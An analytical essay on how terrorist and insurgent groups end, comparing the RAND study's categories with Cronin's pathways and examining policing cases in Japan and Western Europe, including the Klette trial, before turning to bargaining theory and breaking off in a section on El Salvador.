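# How Terrorist and Insurgent Groups Come to an End

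## What a terrorist group is, and the ways one can end

A terrorist group is a non-state organisation that uses or threatens violence to intimidate a wider audience for a political or social aim. Most eventually stop. Some end when police arrest the members, the leaders sign a peace agreement or an army destroys the group. A few win. Others fall apart through quarrels, exhaustion or the disgust of the people they claim to fight for, and some turn into something else, such as a political party or a drug business.

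Governments want to know which of these endings they can bring about. Much of the debate relies on a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) traced what had happened to 648 groups and found that armies had ended very few of them. The conclusions that count can support depend on how Jones and Libicki defined "group" and "end".

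### Terrorist groups and insurgencies

No definition of terrorism is generally accepted. Jones and Libicki define it as politically motivated violence against noncombatants, meant to frighten a target audience. They exclude governments, however many civilians a government kills, on the grounds that states have different resources and face different pressures, and that policymakers mostly want to know how to deal with non-state terrorism. A group must also have some command structure, even a loose one, so a lone attacker does not count.

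The term "noncombatants" is hard to apply because many groups attack both soldiers and civilians. Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), asked whether researchers should separate groups that attack only civilians from groups that also attack officials, and if so, how. He raised the question in *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends*, a 2011 exchange of reviews by Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues. No one has a clear answer, and the datasets mix the two kinds of group.

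An insurgency is an armed campaign to overthrow a government or secede from a state. To rule out minor unrest, Jones and Libicki require more than 1,000 deaths over the course of the war and more than 100 on each side. The second requirement excludes one-sided killing, such as a massacre of a thousand villagers in which the attackers lose nobody.

The categories overlap, since an insurgent army that also attacks civilians is a terrorist group too. The Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone and the Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, were both. But most terrorist groups never come close to the threshold for an insurgency. Nearly two-thirds of those active since 1968 had fewer than 100 members, and groups that small are unlikely to lose 100 people.

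Groups that do become insurgents end differently from the rest. Nearly half of them ended by negotiating a settlement, a quarter won, and 19 percent lost to military force, according to the summary of the RAND report. (The report's second chapter puts the military share at 25 percent. The two figures do not agree, and the text does not explain the difference.)

Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of strategy whose book *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) was the subject of that roundtable, draws the line more sharply. She argues that an organisation that relies mainly on terrorist tactics differs from a faction in a civil war, and that scholars go wrong when they apply ideas about civil wars to it. This distinction changes what counts as an ending. For Cronin, a terrorist group that grows into a full insurgency has left terrorism behind, whereas under Jones and Libicki's rules it is still active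 as long as it keeps attacking civilians.

### Three meanings of "ending"

"The group ended" can mean that the organisation dissolved, that its violence stopped, or that the wider campaign it belonged to stopped. These often happen at the same time, but when they don't, researchers can disagree about when the group ended, or whether it ended at all.

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. By 1997 the group was bankrupt and most of its leaders were in jail. It continued under a new name, Aleph, but according to Jones and Libicki it had nothing more to do with terrorism.

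Northern Ireland is a less clear-cut case. The IRA ended its terrorist activity after the negotiations that produced the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. More than a year later, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *How Terrorism Ends* (1999), neither the IRA nor its Loyalist opponents had handed in any weapons, and some other armed groups had stayed out of the peace process. The IRA had therefore stopped its violence while remaining intact and well armed, and the wider campaign was not quite over.

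A group can also end by splintering, in which it breaks up and its members join or found other groups. The attacks often continue after the group's name disappears.

The JVP, a Maoist group in Sri Lanka described in the United States Institute of Peace report, is a harder case. In April 1971 it attacked five police stations in one night. The army put down the uprising with help from India, Pakistan, China and the United States, and the group virtually ceased to exist. In 1977 politicians let it re-establish itself as a legal party, partly to show that it could not survive in open politics, and in a 1981 election it won less than 5 percent of the vote. In 1987 Indian troops arrived to enforce a peace agreement in Sri Lanka's other war, against Tamil separatists, and the JVP took up violence again, with the same leader but an almost entirely new membership. By early 1990 the government had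 killed the whole leadership, in fighting that took more than 300 lives a week at its height. A dataset must count the JVP either as one group that ended twice or as two groups with the same name, and either choice is defensible.

Jones and Libicki date a group's end from the earliest evidence that it no longer existed or no longer used terrorism. Their rule therefore combines the first two meanings and leaves out the third. In all of these endings, the group made no further attacks under its own name. That is a sensible thing to look for in newspaper reports, but a group's members can go on fighting under another name.

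### From lists of causes to categories

Jon Alterman, who wrote the introduction to the 2011 roundtable, recalled that around the turn of the century the world's leading academic experts on terrorism could fit into "a not very large conference room".

Ross and Gurr (1989), in *Why Terrorism Subsides*, avoided the problem of names by counting attacks instead of groups. In Canada, terrorist events averaged more than 40 a year from 1968 to 1971, then declined through the late 1970s. In the United States, they fell from about 120 a year in the mid-1970s to 12 a year in 1984–1986. Ross and Gurr attributed some of the decline in both countries to politics, which had partly resolved the issues behind the violence, and some to the police. They wrote that arrests and convictions in Quebec between 1970 and 1972 "coincided with" the end of separatist violence, which does not claim that the arrests caused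 it. Later writers have not always been as careful. Research on backlash, the loss of support that follows violence a group's own public finds intolerable, also goes back in part to this article.

Martha Crenshaw, one of the few political scientists who worked on terrorism before it was fashionable, offered a broader scheme at a workshop in April 1999. Alterman (1999), in *How Terrorism Ends*, the institute's report of that workshop, lists five situations in which terrorism may end:

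- success, where the group gets what it wanted;
- preliminary success, where it has won recognition for its cause and further attacks would only alienate supporters;
- organisational breakdown, where recruits or money dry up;
- dwindling support, among the population or among foreign sponsors;
- new alternatives, such as mass protest, negotiation or a more conventional kind of war.

Crenshaw kept a separate list of what governments can do: deter (which includes military strikes and the assassination of leaders), prosecute, protect targets, and negotiate. In her scheme, an arrest is a government action that may or may not lead to organisational breakdown, rather than an ending in itself. She warned that raids and arrests can feed a group's myths of martyrdom and make it more secretive. Later writers merged the two lists and counted "policing" alongside "victory" as a way for a group to end.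 This made endings much easier to count, but it also made it easier to forget that someone has to show the police work caused the breakdown.

Cronin (2006), in the article *How al-Qaida Ends*, argued that al-Qaida would end as earlier groups had, that scholars had barely studied those earlier endings, and that groups in their last stages are often at their most dangerous. Her 2009 book extended the argument to nearly 500 groups and six pathways. She treated each campaign as a contest among three parties, which Graham's review of the book lists as "the group, the government, and the audience". The pathways are listed below, with examples that Cronin gave in the journal CTC Sentinel.

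Decapitation is the literature's term for capturing or killing the leader, as when Peru arrested Abimael Guzmán of the Shining Path. Negotiation brings the group into legitimate politics, as with the IRA. Success means the group achieves its aims, as the armed wing of the African National Congress did when apartheid ended. Failure means the group implodes or loses public support because it cannot pass the cause to a new generation, its members fight among themselves, or it kills the wrong people. Repression is defeat by overwhelming force, whether by an army abroad or by police at home. Reorientation means the group moves on to crime, insurgency or conventional war. Graham quotes Cronin's comment on this pathway that the end of terrorism "is not necessarily the beginning of peace". Her example of a group that moved on to crime is the FARC, the Colombian guerrillas.

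Cronin argues that the pathways overlap. Her list places the Shining Path under both leadership removal and repression, and Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine group, under both leadership removal and reorientation. She therefore objects to any chart that gives each group a single cause. In CTC Sentinel, she criticized a 2010 tally of 232 groups by Leonard Weinberg and Arie Perliger. It attributed 30.6 percent of endings to the capture or killing of leaders and had no entry for negotiation, although Weinberg and Perliger agreed in their text that causes reinforce one another. She noted that within days the chart was circulating on military blogs without the article.

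The objection applies to Jones and Libicki as well. They accept that groups typically end through a combination of factors, but for each group they ask which factor "carried the most weight in pushing the group over the edge". They defend this on practical grounds, since governments have limited money and attention and need to know where to direct them. That is reasonable, but it means that every percentage in the study is based on judgements, and readers cannot tell from the totals which of them were close.

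The RAND study's five categories are policing, military force, splintering, politics and victory. The table below lists Cronin's pathways in the left column and the nearest RAND category in the middle column.

| Pathway | Coded ending | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership removal | Policing or military force | The code depends on whether police or soldiers got the leader |
| Negotiation | Politics | Politics also takes in groups that gave up violence without a deal |
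| Success | Victory | Close match |
| Failure | None | Such groups turn up under policing, politics or splintering |
| Repression | Policing and military force | One pathway spans two codes |
| Reorientation | None | A group that becomes an insurgency and still attacks civilians stays on the active list |
| None | Splintering | Factional infighting comes under failure |

Two of these mismatches are important. First, the RAND study has no category for a group that defeats itself. If a group disgusts its supporters, stops attracting recruits and then loses its last dozen members to the police, the study would probably code it as ended by policing. Yet Cronin considers backlash arguably the most common way for groups to leave terrorism, as Max Abrahms reports in the roundtable by Alterman and colleagues. The RAND percentages therefore cannot confirm or refute her claim. Second, Cronin's repression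 category includes both police coercion and military force, so her pathways cannot show which of the two works better, which is what Jones and Libicki set out to measure.

### The RAND count

Jones and Libicki took their groups from a database of terrorist incidents that RAND helped to run. The database began in 1968, drew on media reports, and recorded only international incidents until 1998, so a small group that bombed a few buildings in its own country in 1975 may well be missing.

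Of the 648 groups they found between 1968 and 2006, 244 were still active at the close. Another 136 had splintered, and the two left these out of their percentages because the members went on using terrorism elsewhere. That leaves 268 groups that ended and, for the most part, took their violence with them:

| How the group ended | Groups | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43 percent |
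| Policing | 107 | 40 percent |
| Victory | 27 | 10 percent |
| Military force | 20 | 7 percent |

The last row made the study contentious. The United States had spent seven years on what it called a war on terrorism, with military force as its main instrument, and two RAND researchers now reported that force had been the primary cause of 20 endings in almost four decades. They concluded that there was "no battlefield solution to terrorism" and that police and intelligence work should be the backbone of the effort against al-Qaida. They made an exception for insurgencies, where they thought military force was usually necessary.

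In the top row, Jones and Libicki use "politics" both for groups that negotiated peace and for groups that simply went back to peaceful protest. Some of the 114 groups did negotiate. The FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement in El Salvador, signed accords in January 1992 that ended a civil war, and it began to disarm. But the category also includes a handful of activists who bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 over the imprisonment of an American journalist, then gave up violence without any government negotiating with them.

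Victories should also be interpreted with caution, because the two researchers say that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of them. Several Armenian groups, for instance, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, which they had done nothing to cause. Cronin's success rate of about 5 percent looks lower than RAND's because she divided by all the groups she studied. RAND's 27 victories are 4 percent of all 648 groups in its data, so the two datasets closely agree on this point.

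### Four positions

Four views of what ends terrorist groups come out of this literature, and most writers hold some mixture of them.

Advocates of policing argue that a group unwilling to give up violence ends when police and intelligence services, who live among the population and know it, find and remove the group's essential members. Those who favour political settlement reply that where a cause has broad support, new fighters simply replace those arrested, and violence stops when the people behind it get a peaceful way to pursue enough of what they want. Advocates of military force argue that some groups are too large and too well armed for any police service, and only an army can destroy them or convince them that they cannot win. Others argue that most groups ruin themselves through infighting, failed leadership successions and attacks that revolt their own supporters, so a government's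 first duty is to avoid rescuing them by overreacting.

Some of the disagreement is about how to classify endings, since changing the rules or including groups that splintered changes the share of groups counted under each type of ending. Some of it is about what would have happened anyway. If most groups collapse within a few years regardless of what governments do, whichever method a government was using at the time will tend to get the credit. Governments also use police against small groups and military force against large ones, so a direct comparison of success rates makes military force look less effective than it is. Researchers also disagree about whether breaking up a group reduces the violence or spreads it.

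A group's ending may not last. A researcher closing a dataset in 1976 would have had good reason to record the JVP as defeated by military force, but the group later took up arms again.

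## The case for policing, and the dismantling of Europe's left-wing groups

Jones and Libicki favored policing over military force because police had ended far more of the groups they studied than armies had. They used "policing" to cover gathering information, getting informants inside a group, arresting its essential members, and passing laws that make it a crime to raise money or recruit for it.

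Much of the best evidence comes from Western Europe, where left-wing groups bombed, kidnapped and killed from about 1970 until 2002. All of the well-known groups are gone. How much credit the police deserve varies considerably by country.

### What police can do that soldiers cannot

Police work in a town before a terrorist group forms and after it has gone, so they know who has moved in and which shopkeeper will talk. Soldiers usually come from elsewhere and train to fight formations, which a group of a few dozen members never fields. If soldiers garrison a district, attacks there may fall for a while, but the RAND study, following the counterinsurgency writer David Galula, warns that the group will move its activity to another area.

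Police can also arrest one person in a block of flats and leave the neighbours alone. The neighbours have information the police need, and a mass round-up or an air strike gives them a reason to stop talking. Bruce Hoffman, an American terrorism scholar whom RAND quotes, wants officers to build relationships with clerics, teachers, business owners and local politicians because, he argues, the best intelligence comes from the places where terrorists hide.

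Informants inside the group can tell police the most, but they take time to acquire. Police must either win over a member or send in an outsider and wait for the members to trust him.

The RAND study also draws on Lindsay Clutterbuck, who argues that terrorism is a crime and that a liberal democracy should deal with it mainly through its courts. At trial, members appear in public as murderers and kidnappers, which is not how they like to see themselves. But prosecutors need evidence they can show a judge without exposing the informant, and they have the least of it when the suspect has not yet attacked anyone. Police often get round this by charging suspects with other crimes, such as drug trafficking.

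Police pressure can also work on people the police never catch. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German, took part in the 1975 seizure of oil ministers in Vienna and then left the underground. He wrote that he was tired of running and hiding and could not get used to his comrades' callousness about human life. RAND uses his case to argue that "politics" and "policing" are hard to separate, since a group may give up violence partly because the police have made it so unpleasant.

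Two American cases, which the study takes from Ross and Gurr, show policing in its simplest form. The Black Liberation Army, which disillusioned Black Panthers founded in 1971, ambushed police about 20 times. Within three years 18 members were in custody, and those still free carried out only a few more attacks. The United Freedom Front claimed responsibility for about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s. Police arrested all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985.

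### How one arrest leads to the next

An underground group has to rent flats, forge papers, store weapons and move cash, and each task leaves traces that connect one member to another. Successful police campaigns tend to follow those traces in much the same order.

First the police catch somebody, often by luck, through a document check, a landlord's tip or a bomb that goes off early. The suspect is frightened and faces a long sentence, and interrogators may have something to offer in return for names. Police use the names, along with keys, notebooks, rent receipts and fingerprints from the suspect's flat, to map who knows whom. They use the map to raid safe houses and seize weapons, documents and money. The members still at large then need a new flat, new papers and cash, so they turn to old friends whom the police may already be watching, or they rob a bank. Some of them get caught, and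 the police repeat the process with more information.

Whether a chain of arrests continues depends on how many further arrests each one produces. If each leads to half of another on average, the chain will average two arrests in total, including the first. If the average stays above one, the chain will tend to continue until there is hardly anyone left to arrest. Leaders can lower the average by dividing members into cells that don't know each other's names, though this makes operations slower and clumsier. Governments can raise it by rewarding prisoners who talk. A steady supply of recruits can fully offset the losses.

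### Aum Shinrikyo: a late start and a fast finish

Japanese police had many reasons to investigate Aum Shinrikyo before it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented worried parents, along with his wife and son. They lynched an uncooperative member in February 1994. That April, the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, complained in a sermon that aircraft were spraying him with poison gases such as sarin. Two months later, the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In November, police found traces of the chemical in soil near an Aum compound, and the newspaper Yomiuri reported this on New Year's Day 1995. In February 1995, members kidnapped and murdered a Tokyo notary.

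RAND's claim that Aum built up its stockpiles "without raising police suspicion" is too generous to the police. Its explanation of why they held back is more convincing. The law barred preventive surveillance. A 1951 statute, passed in reaction to the military government's persecution of religion, gave registered faiths unusually strong protection from the state. The domestic intelligence agency dated from 1952, and its job had been to watch communists.

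Two days after the subway attack, police raided 25 sites, with some officers wearing gas masks and carrying canaries. They distributed about 1.6 million posters and brochures. Members in custody identified others, and by 16 May, when investigators found Asahara at one of the compounds, police had arrested more than 200 people. By mid-1996 the total had passed 400.

Most of the charges were for crimes unrelated to sarin, such as kidnapping and drug offences. Police arrested Aum's "minister of construction" for trespassing, its spokesman for perjury and its lawyer for libel. Meanwhile, the courts revoked the group's religious status, froze its assets and declared it bankrupt in March 1996. Police also advised members who wanted to leave and worked with schools to resettle the children.

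The government could have gone further by using a 1952 law against subversion to stop Aum from recruiting, raising money or publishing. But in January 1997 the responsible commission refused to apply the law because it saw too little evidence that the group could attack again. The religion therefore survived under surveillance, but the armed organisation did not. In July 2000 Russian police arrested five former members of Aum's Russian branch who, according to RAND, were stockpiling weapons to attack Japanese cities and free Asahara.

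### Italy: paying for information with years of prison

Renato Curcio and a few other radicals founded the Red Brigades in Milan in 1970. The group grew to several hundred members, which made it the largest of its kind in Western Europe. In 1974 the Carabinieri, a national police force with military status, gave General Carlo Alberto Dalla Chiesa a small unit in Turin to investigate the group. That September the unit's infiltrator, a former friar named Silvano Girotto, led its officers to Curcio and another founder, Alberto Franceschini.

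The authorities soon disbanded the unit, and the group recovered. Curcio's wife, Mara Cagol, broke him out of jail in February 1975. Police recaptured him the next year, but by then more hardline leaders had taken over. In March 1978 they kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and killed his five bodyguards. They murdered Moro 55 days later.

That summer the government brought Dalla Chiesa back with wider powers. Arrests increased, and in February 1980 his men caught Patrizio Peci, who ran the Red Brigades' Turin branch. After Peci talked, the authorities made dozens of arrests, and Carabinieri killed four members in a raid in Genoa. In 1981 the group kidnapped and murdered Peci's brother.

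Peci had an incentive that earlier prisoners had lacked. A decree of December 1979, which parliament confirmed two months later, reduced sentences for members who broke with the group and helped the police. They could get 12 to 20 years instead of life, and shorter sentences were cut by between a third and a half. A law of May 1982 offered better terms to those who came forward within a fixed period. A 1987 law gave smaller reductions to prisoners who renounced violence but would not inform on anyone.

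In the last big operation of this period, arrests again produced information that led to more arrests. In December 1981 the Red Brigades kidnapped James Dozier, an American general at a NATO headquarters in Verona. Police made one arrest after another until a suspect led them to a flat in Padua, where a special police unit freed Dozier on 28 January 1982 without firing a shot. Antonio Savasta, one of the captured kidnappers, also cooperated, which led to more arrests.

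RAND puts the number of repentant terrorists at 389 "by 1989", but the date is doubtful because the footnote cites a book that Leonard Weinberg and William Eubank published in 1987. The study discusses the repentance policy under political endings, as an example of members leaving violence without a peace agreement. The policy seems much more like policing, since the government reduced sentences in exchange for information that would help it dismantle the groups.

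The policy was also unfair, which is hard to avoid because the prisoners with the most to tell are often the most guilty. The leader of a small group that murdered the journalist Walter Tobagi in 1980 confessed, informed on others and walked free at the end of his trial in 1983. Italians argued bitterly about cases like that. The laws still probably saved lives, because each confession made it more dangerous for the remaining members to trust one another.

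After the original Red Brigades ended, a new and much smaller group took the name and murdered two government advisers on labour law, one in 1999 and another in 2002. It broke up after a routine document check on a train in March 2003 turned into a gunfight. A policeman and a member of the group died, and police captured another member, whose belongings helped them find the rest.

### West Germany: three generations

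The West German police caught the founders of the Red Army Faction (RAF) sooner, but with less effect. Andreas Baader, Gudrun Ensslin and Ulrike Meinhof formed the group in 1970, and all three were in custody by the end of June 1972. Their arrests motivated a second generation of recruits, who wanted to free them. In 1977 these recruits murdered the federal prosecutor, a leading banker and Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation.

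Horst Herold, who ran the Federal Criminal Police Office, thought computers could find the people responsible by taking a large list and removing everyone who had an innocent explanation. Someone living underground, for instance, will not pay an electricity bill from a bank account. In Frankfurt in 1979, police therefore took the customers who paid in cash and removed every name that matched official registers, such as those of residents and car owners. By Herold's account, two false names remained, one used by a drug dealer and the other by Rolf Heissler, an RAF member whom police then arrested.

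Two years earlier, a local policeman might have saved Schleyer's life. Shortly after the kidnapping, he reported a flat in Erftstadt, near Cologne, where a young woman had paid the deposit in cash. The kidnappers were holding Schleyer there. The report went astray between offices, and nobody searched the flat. The policing argument relies on this kind of local knowledge, but here it was useless because the national investigation lost track of it.

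Police were lucky again in the autumn of 1982, when mushroom pickers found a buried cache in woods near Frankfurt. Papers inside led police to other caches, which they also watched. In November they arrested the two leading figures of the second generation, Brigitte Mohnhaupt and Christian Klar, within a week of each other.

A third generation formed anyway. It was small and careful, and police have never established who carried out most of its murders. They are known to have penetrated it only once, through an informant, Klaus Steinmetz, who in June 1993 led officers to Birgit Hogefeld and Wolfgang Grams at the railway station in Bad Kleinen. The officers arrested Hogefeld, while Grams and a policeman died in a shooting. *Zwischen Knast und Reithalle* (2026), an article in the communist weekly Unsere Zeit, calls Grams's death murder, but prosecutors at the time concluded that he had shot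 himself.

By then the RAF was already winding down. In April 1992 it had announced that it would stop killing, a few months after the justice minister raised the possibility of early release for some of its imprisoned members. It issued its final statement in 1998. Mackenzie (2026), in *Accused German Red Army Faction militant sentenced to 13 years*, puts its victims at about 34 and says the group petered out as its members were arrested or killed. That account fits the first two generations well but the third badly, because the police could not find several of the people who gave up in the 1990s.

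### Daniela Klette

Prosecutors say Daniela Klette was one of those people. She had disappeared by 1990 and lived in Berlin under a false name, giving private lessons and going to capoeira classes. Police arrested her on 26 February 2024, almost 26 years after the RAF dissolved.

How they found her is not entirely clear. Mackenzie credits an investigative journalist who used facial recognition software. *Germany* (2026), a report by the German public broadcaster DW, says police in Lower Saxony received a tip about her flat in late 2023. In December of that year a crime podcast asked the journalist Michael Colborne to compare old photographs of her with newer ones online. Applying Herold's idea as a private citizen, he matched her to pictures from a capoeira studio in about half an hour.

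On 27 May 2026 a court in Verden sentenced Klette, then 67, to 13 years in prison for a series of robberies between 1999 and 2016. The court found that she had robbed cash transporters and supermarkets with two other suspected former members, Ernst-Volker Staub and Burkhard Garweg, to pay for their life in hiding. Prosecutors put the haul at €2.4 million in the indictment. Police usually exploit fugitives' need to raise money this way, but according to Unsere Zeit, investigators first suspected a link to the three after a robbery in June 2015, 16 years after the robberies began.

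Federal prosecutors have also charged her over three RAF attacks. According to DW, these are an attempted bombing of a Deutsche Bank building in 1990, a shooting at the American embassy in Bonn in 1991, and the 1993 bombing of a newly built, still empty prison, which did about €73 million of damage. Her lawyers say the DNA evidence consists of mixed traces and proves little. According to idowa's *Warum der Generalbundesanwalt an Klette-Anklage festhält* (2026), a news-agency report from mid-June, the robbery conviction was not yet final, and the Frankfurt court had not decided whether to admit the new charges. Too much time had passed to prosecute her for belonging to the RAF.

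Her arrest has not led to a series of others. According to Unsere Zeit, a prosecutor appealed to her the next day to get Staub and Garweg to turn themselves in, and police were still looking for both at the time of the verdict. In court, Klette did not confirm that she had been a member of the RAF. She said the state knew next to nothing about the group's last generation and that she hoped it would stay that way.

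### France, Belgium and Greece

Action Directe began its attacks in France in 1979. Police arrested its leaders, Jean-Marc Rouillan and Nathalie Ménigon, in 1980, but a new government released them under an amnesty the next year, hoping they would stop. They went back underground, and the group murdered a general, René Audran, in January 1985 and the head of Renault, Georges Besse, in November 1986. Police ended the group in February 1987, when they surrounded a farmhouse near Orléans and arrested Rouillan, Ménigon and two others, who made up most of the remaining leadership.

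Belgium's Communist Combatant Cells (CCC) lasted little more than a year. From October 1984 they bombed company offices, NATO pipelines and similar targets, usually with a warning. One of the explosions killed two firefighters in May 1985. That December police arrested the leader, Pierre Carette, and three companions in Namur, and the bombings stopped. The courts gave all four life sentences.

Greece is the most instructive case, because police there went 27 years without arresting a single member of 17 November. Its name comes from the date in 1973 when the military dictatorship crushed a student uprising. The group began in December 1975 by murdering Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and went on to kill 23 people.

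Part of the explanation is how the group was organized and how it behaved. It was tiny, and friendship or family ties held much of it together. Three of the men later convicted were brothers. Members kept ordinary jobs and lived under their own names, so most never needed false papers or a hiding place. They attacked only a few times in most years. They also kept away from foreign groups, so the Greek police learned nothing about them from arrests in Germany or Italy.

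Conditions in Greece explain the rest. After the dictatorship, many Greeks distrusted the police, and some felt some sympathy for attacks on Americans and on the old regime's torturers. Investigators lacked forensic skill and good witnesses.

Pressure grew after the group murdered a British military attaché, Stephen Saunders, in June 2000. British detectives came to help, the Greek parliament passed a stronger law in 2001, and the government had to give reassurances about the 2004 Olympics. But the breakthrough came by accident on 29 June 2002, when a bomb went off in the hands of Savvas Xiros, an icon painter, in the port of Piraeus. Near him police found a revolver that the group had taken from a murdered policeman. They traced his keys to a flat in Athens full of weapons and proclamations, and soon found a second flat.

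Xiros talked to investigators in hospital, although he later said he had done so because of drugs and pressure. His brothers were in custody within weeks. On 17 July police caught Alexandros Giotopoulos, whom a court later convicted as the leader, and in September the chief gunman, Dimitris Koufodinas, surrendered. The court convicted 15 people in December 2003.

17 November had been protected from arrest because its members all knew one another and hardly any outsiders had joined for years. Once one member was caught, these same features made the group vulnerable. The first prisoner could identify a large part of the group, and there were no newer recruits to carry on. The members had apparently made few plans for what to do after an arrest.

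### Small groups in rich countries

Critics can accept these accounts and still doubt the lesson. Most of the groups were tiny, and they operated in wealthy states with competent police and working courts. Few people outside their own circles shared their goals, and by the 1980s even fewer did. The RAND study itself quotes Cronin's remark that the left-wing groups of the 1970s could not explain their goals clearly enough to pass them on to successors. The police may only have arrested the last members of movements that would have ended anyway.

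West Germany is the best evidence for this view. Police arrested few members of the RAF's third generation, but the group gave up anyway. Hans-Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project, a think tank, told DW that by the mid-1990s the group no longer had a clear agenda. Greece is evidence against the view. If fading appeal were enough to end a group, the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe should have ended 17 November, but it was still murdering people eleven years later and stopped when police caught its members.

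Italy fits the objection least well. The Red Brigades had hundreds of members and many sympathisers in factories and universities when Peci began to talk, and two years later the organisation was falling apart. The murders of Moro and of ordinary workers had already repelled some sympathisers on the left, but that alone would not have led police to the group's members. Most plausibly, the loss of appeal cut off the supply of recruits, while confessions allowed police to arrest the members who were left. In 1972 the West German police had arrested members without cutting off recruitment, and five years later they faced a deadlier group.

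The European cases support only the claim that police can destroy a clandestine group quickly when they get a first arrest, when they can persuade prisoners to talk, and when few people are waiting to take the prisoners' places. The case of Aum suggests that such a group can still have a large following. By RAND's figures, Aum had attracted at least 30,000 followers in Russia alone, but few of its followers took part in the violence. Success stories alone cannot show whether governments simply choose policing for the easy cases.

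Jones and Libicki do not recommend policing everywhere. Their study of Aum lists the conditions that helped Japan: a strong state, a government that wanted the group gone, democratic laws, and an opponent that could not fight the security forces in open battle. A weak state may have no police force able to do the work. Some governments shelter the group, as Syria did with Palestinian organisations. In a dictatorship, policing can mean repression. The United States Congress banned most American aid to foreign police forces in 1974 because members feared that it was helping the recipient governments repress their people. Later administrations found ways around the ban.

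The hardest condition to meet is that neighbours must be willing to talk to the police. Schindler believes that several people in Berlin knew who Klette was and kept quiet, and their silence was enough to protect her for decades from one of the best-equipped police forces in the world. Where most families regard the gunmen as their defenders, detectives get few tips, and each arrest may bring the group new recruits.

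## The case for political settlement

The case for political settlement is strongest where an armed group has wide support. If a movement has a million sympathisers, arresting fifty members does not resolve the government's dispute with the rest.

Governments don't often try to negotiate a settlement. Only about 18 percent of the groups in Cronin's 2009 book ever negotiated. Those groups had typically lasted 20 to 25 years, compared with about eight for groups in general, so governments mostly talk to groups they have failed to get rid of. Only about one set of talks in ten failed outright, but few reached a clean resolution. Most dragged on while the violence continued at a lower level.

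### Why both sides keep fighting

Fighting kills people and costs money, so both sides would have done better to agree on the eventual outcome at the start. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they so often fail to do this. He was writing about states, but the same reasoning applies to rebels.

Suppose a government and an armed group are fighting over something worth 100 to each side. The group has a 30 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side will lose the equivalent of 15 in the war. Fighting is then worth 15 to the group (30 minus 15) and 55 to the government (70 minus 15), so any deal that gives the group between 15 and 45 is better for both than fighting.

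One obstacle is that the prize may be impossible to divide. If a holy city must go entirely to one side or the other, the only possible splits are 0 and 100 percent, and both fall outside the range of deals that both sides would accept.

The two sides may also disagree about the odds. If the group thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, it will hold out for at least 55, and the government won't offer more than 45. Talking doesn't easily correct the mistake, because each side has good reason to exaggerate its own strength.

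Even when the government and the group agree on the odds and on a deal, they may not be able to trust each other to keep it. Suppose they settle on 30. If the group hands in its rifles, its chance of winning a new war drops to 10 percent. The group would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so the government could safely take back everything it gave. The group expects this, so it keeps its rifles. This is called the commitment problem. Governments face a similar problem, since a group can use a ceasefire to rest and rearm.

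### Stalemates and guarantees

I. William Zartman, an American scholar of negotiation, argued that enemies negotiate seriously when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can see a way to win and carrying on is painful for both. Each must also believe that the other is looking for a way out. In the example above, a long stalemate brings the two estimates of the odds closer together. It also increases what each side loses by fighting on. If that loss is 25 each instead of 15, the range of acceptable deals widens to between 5 and 55.

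A stalemate painful enough to make leaders negotiate is much easier to identify after talks have succeeded than before. The leaders themselves must feel the pain, and a commander who lives safely abroad may not. Pain can also make people more determined to keep fighting.

Barbara Walter, another American political scientist, focused on the commitment problem. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), she reported that negotiators settled 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 percent of civil wars. Both armies can go home with their weapons after a war between states, but after a civil war one side usually has to disarm and live under a government that includes its enemies. Walter's remedy is for an outside power to check or enforce the deal during the dangerous months of transition. In a later book, which RAND quotes, she found that talks almost always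 succeeded when a third party did this and almost always failed otherwise.

Her result probably overstates what guarantors can do, because outsiders may prefer to send monitors to wars that are nearly over anyway. It is also based on civil wars, and most terrorist groups are far too small for anyone to send a peacekeeping mission.

### Do narrow goals make settlement likelier?

Jones and Libicki treat the group's goals as the most important factor. They rank these from narrowest to broadest: status quo, policy change, territorial change, regime change, empire and social revolution. A government may lose little by changing a policy, but no single government could give al-Qaida a caliphate across the Middle East.

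That part of the argument makes sense, but the part about groups that give up violence without a deal is contradictory. Jones and Libicki first write that narrow goals are harder for terrorists to achieve, which makes groups with such goals readier to try peaceful means. Two pages later, they make the same claim about broad goals instead. In their chapter on El Salvador, they write that broad goals make terrorism look like the only option. Together, these claims would fit almost any result. They also treat regime change as a narrow goal in one chapter and a broad one in another.

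Jones and Libicki's chart counts the groups with each kind of goal that ended through politics. Most of these groups had relatively narrow goals, but there may have been more groups with such goals to begin with. To show that they are more likely to end this way, Jones and Libicki would have to divide each count by the total number of groups with that kind of goal.

Walter found that talks with a third party's help almost always succeeded "regardless of the initial goals" of the participants. If she is right, the success of talks depends more on having a good guarantor than on the participants making modest demands.

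### El Salvador, 1992

The FMLN formed in 1980, when five left-wing organisations joined forces against a military-dominated government that protected a small landowning elite. It wanted democracy, an end to killings by the army and police, and land for farm labourers. The war killed about 75,000 people. By the end the FMLN had more than 12,000 fighters and controlled a third of the country.

In November 1989 the FMLN attacked the Salvadoran capital and occupied some of its richest neighbourhoods. It could enter cities despite the army but could not hold any for more than a few weeks. During the offensive, soldiers from an elite battalion murdered six Jesuits and two women who worked for them, and after that the United States Congress could hardly go on paying for the war without peace talks. Washington, which put more than $6 billion into the government's side over the course of the conflict,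 now threatened to stop unless there was a settlement. The FMLN, meanwhile, was losing Soviet support.

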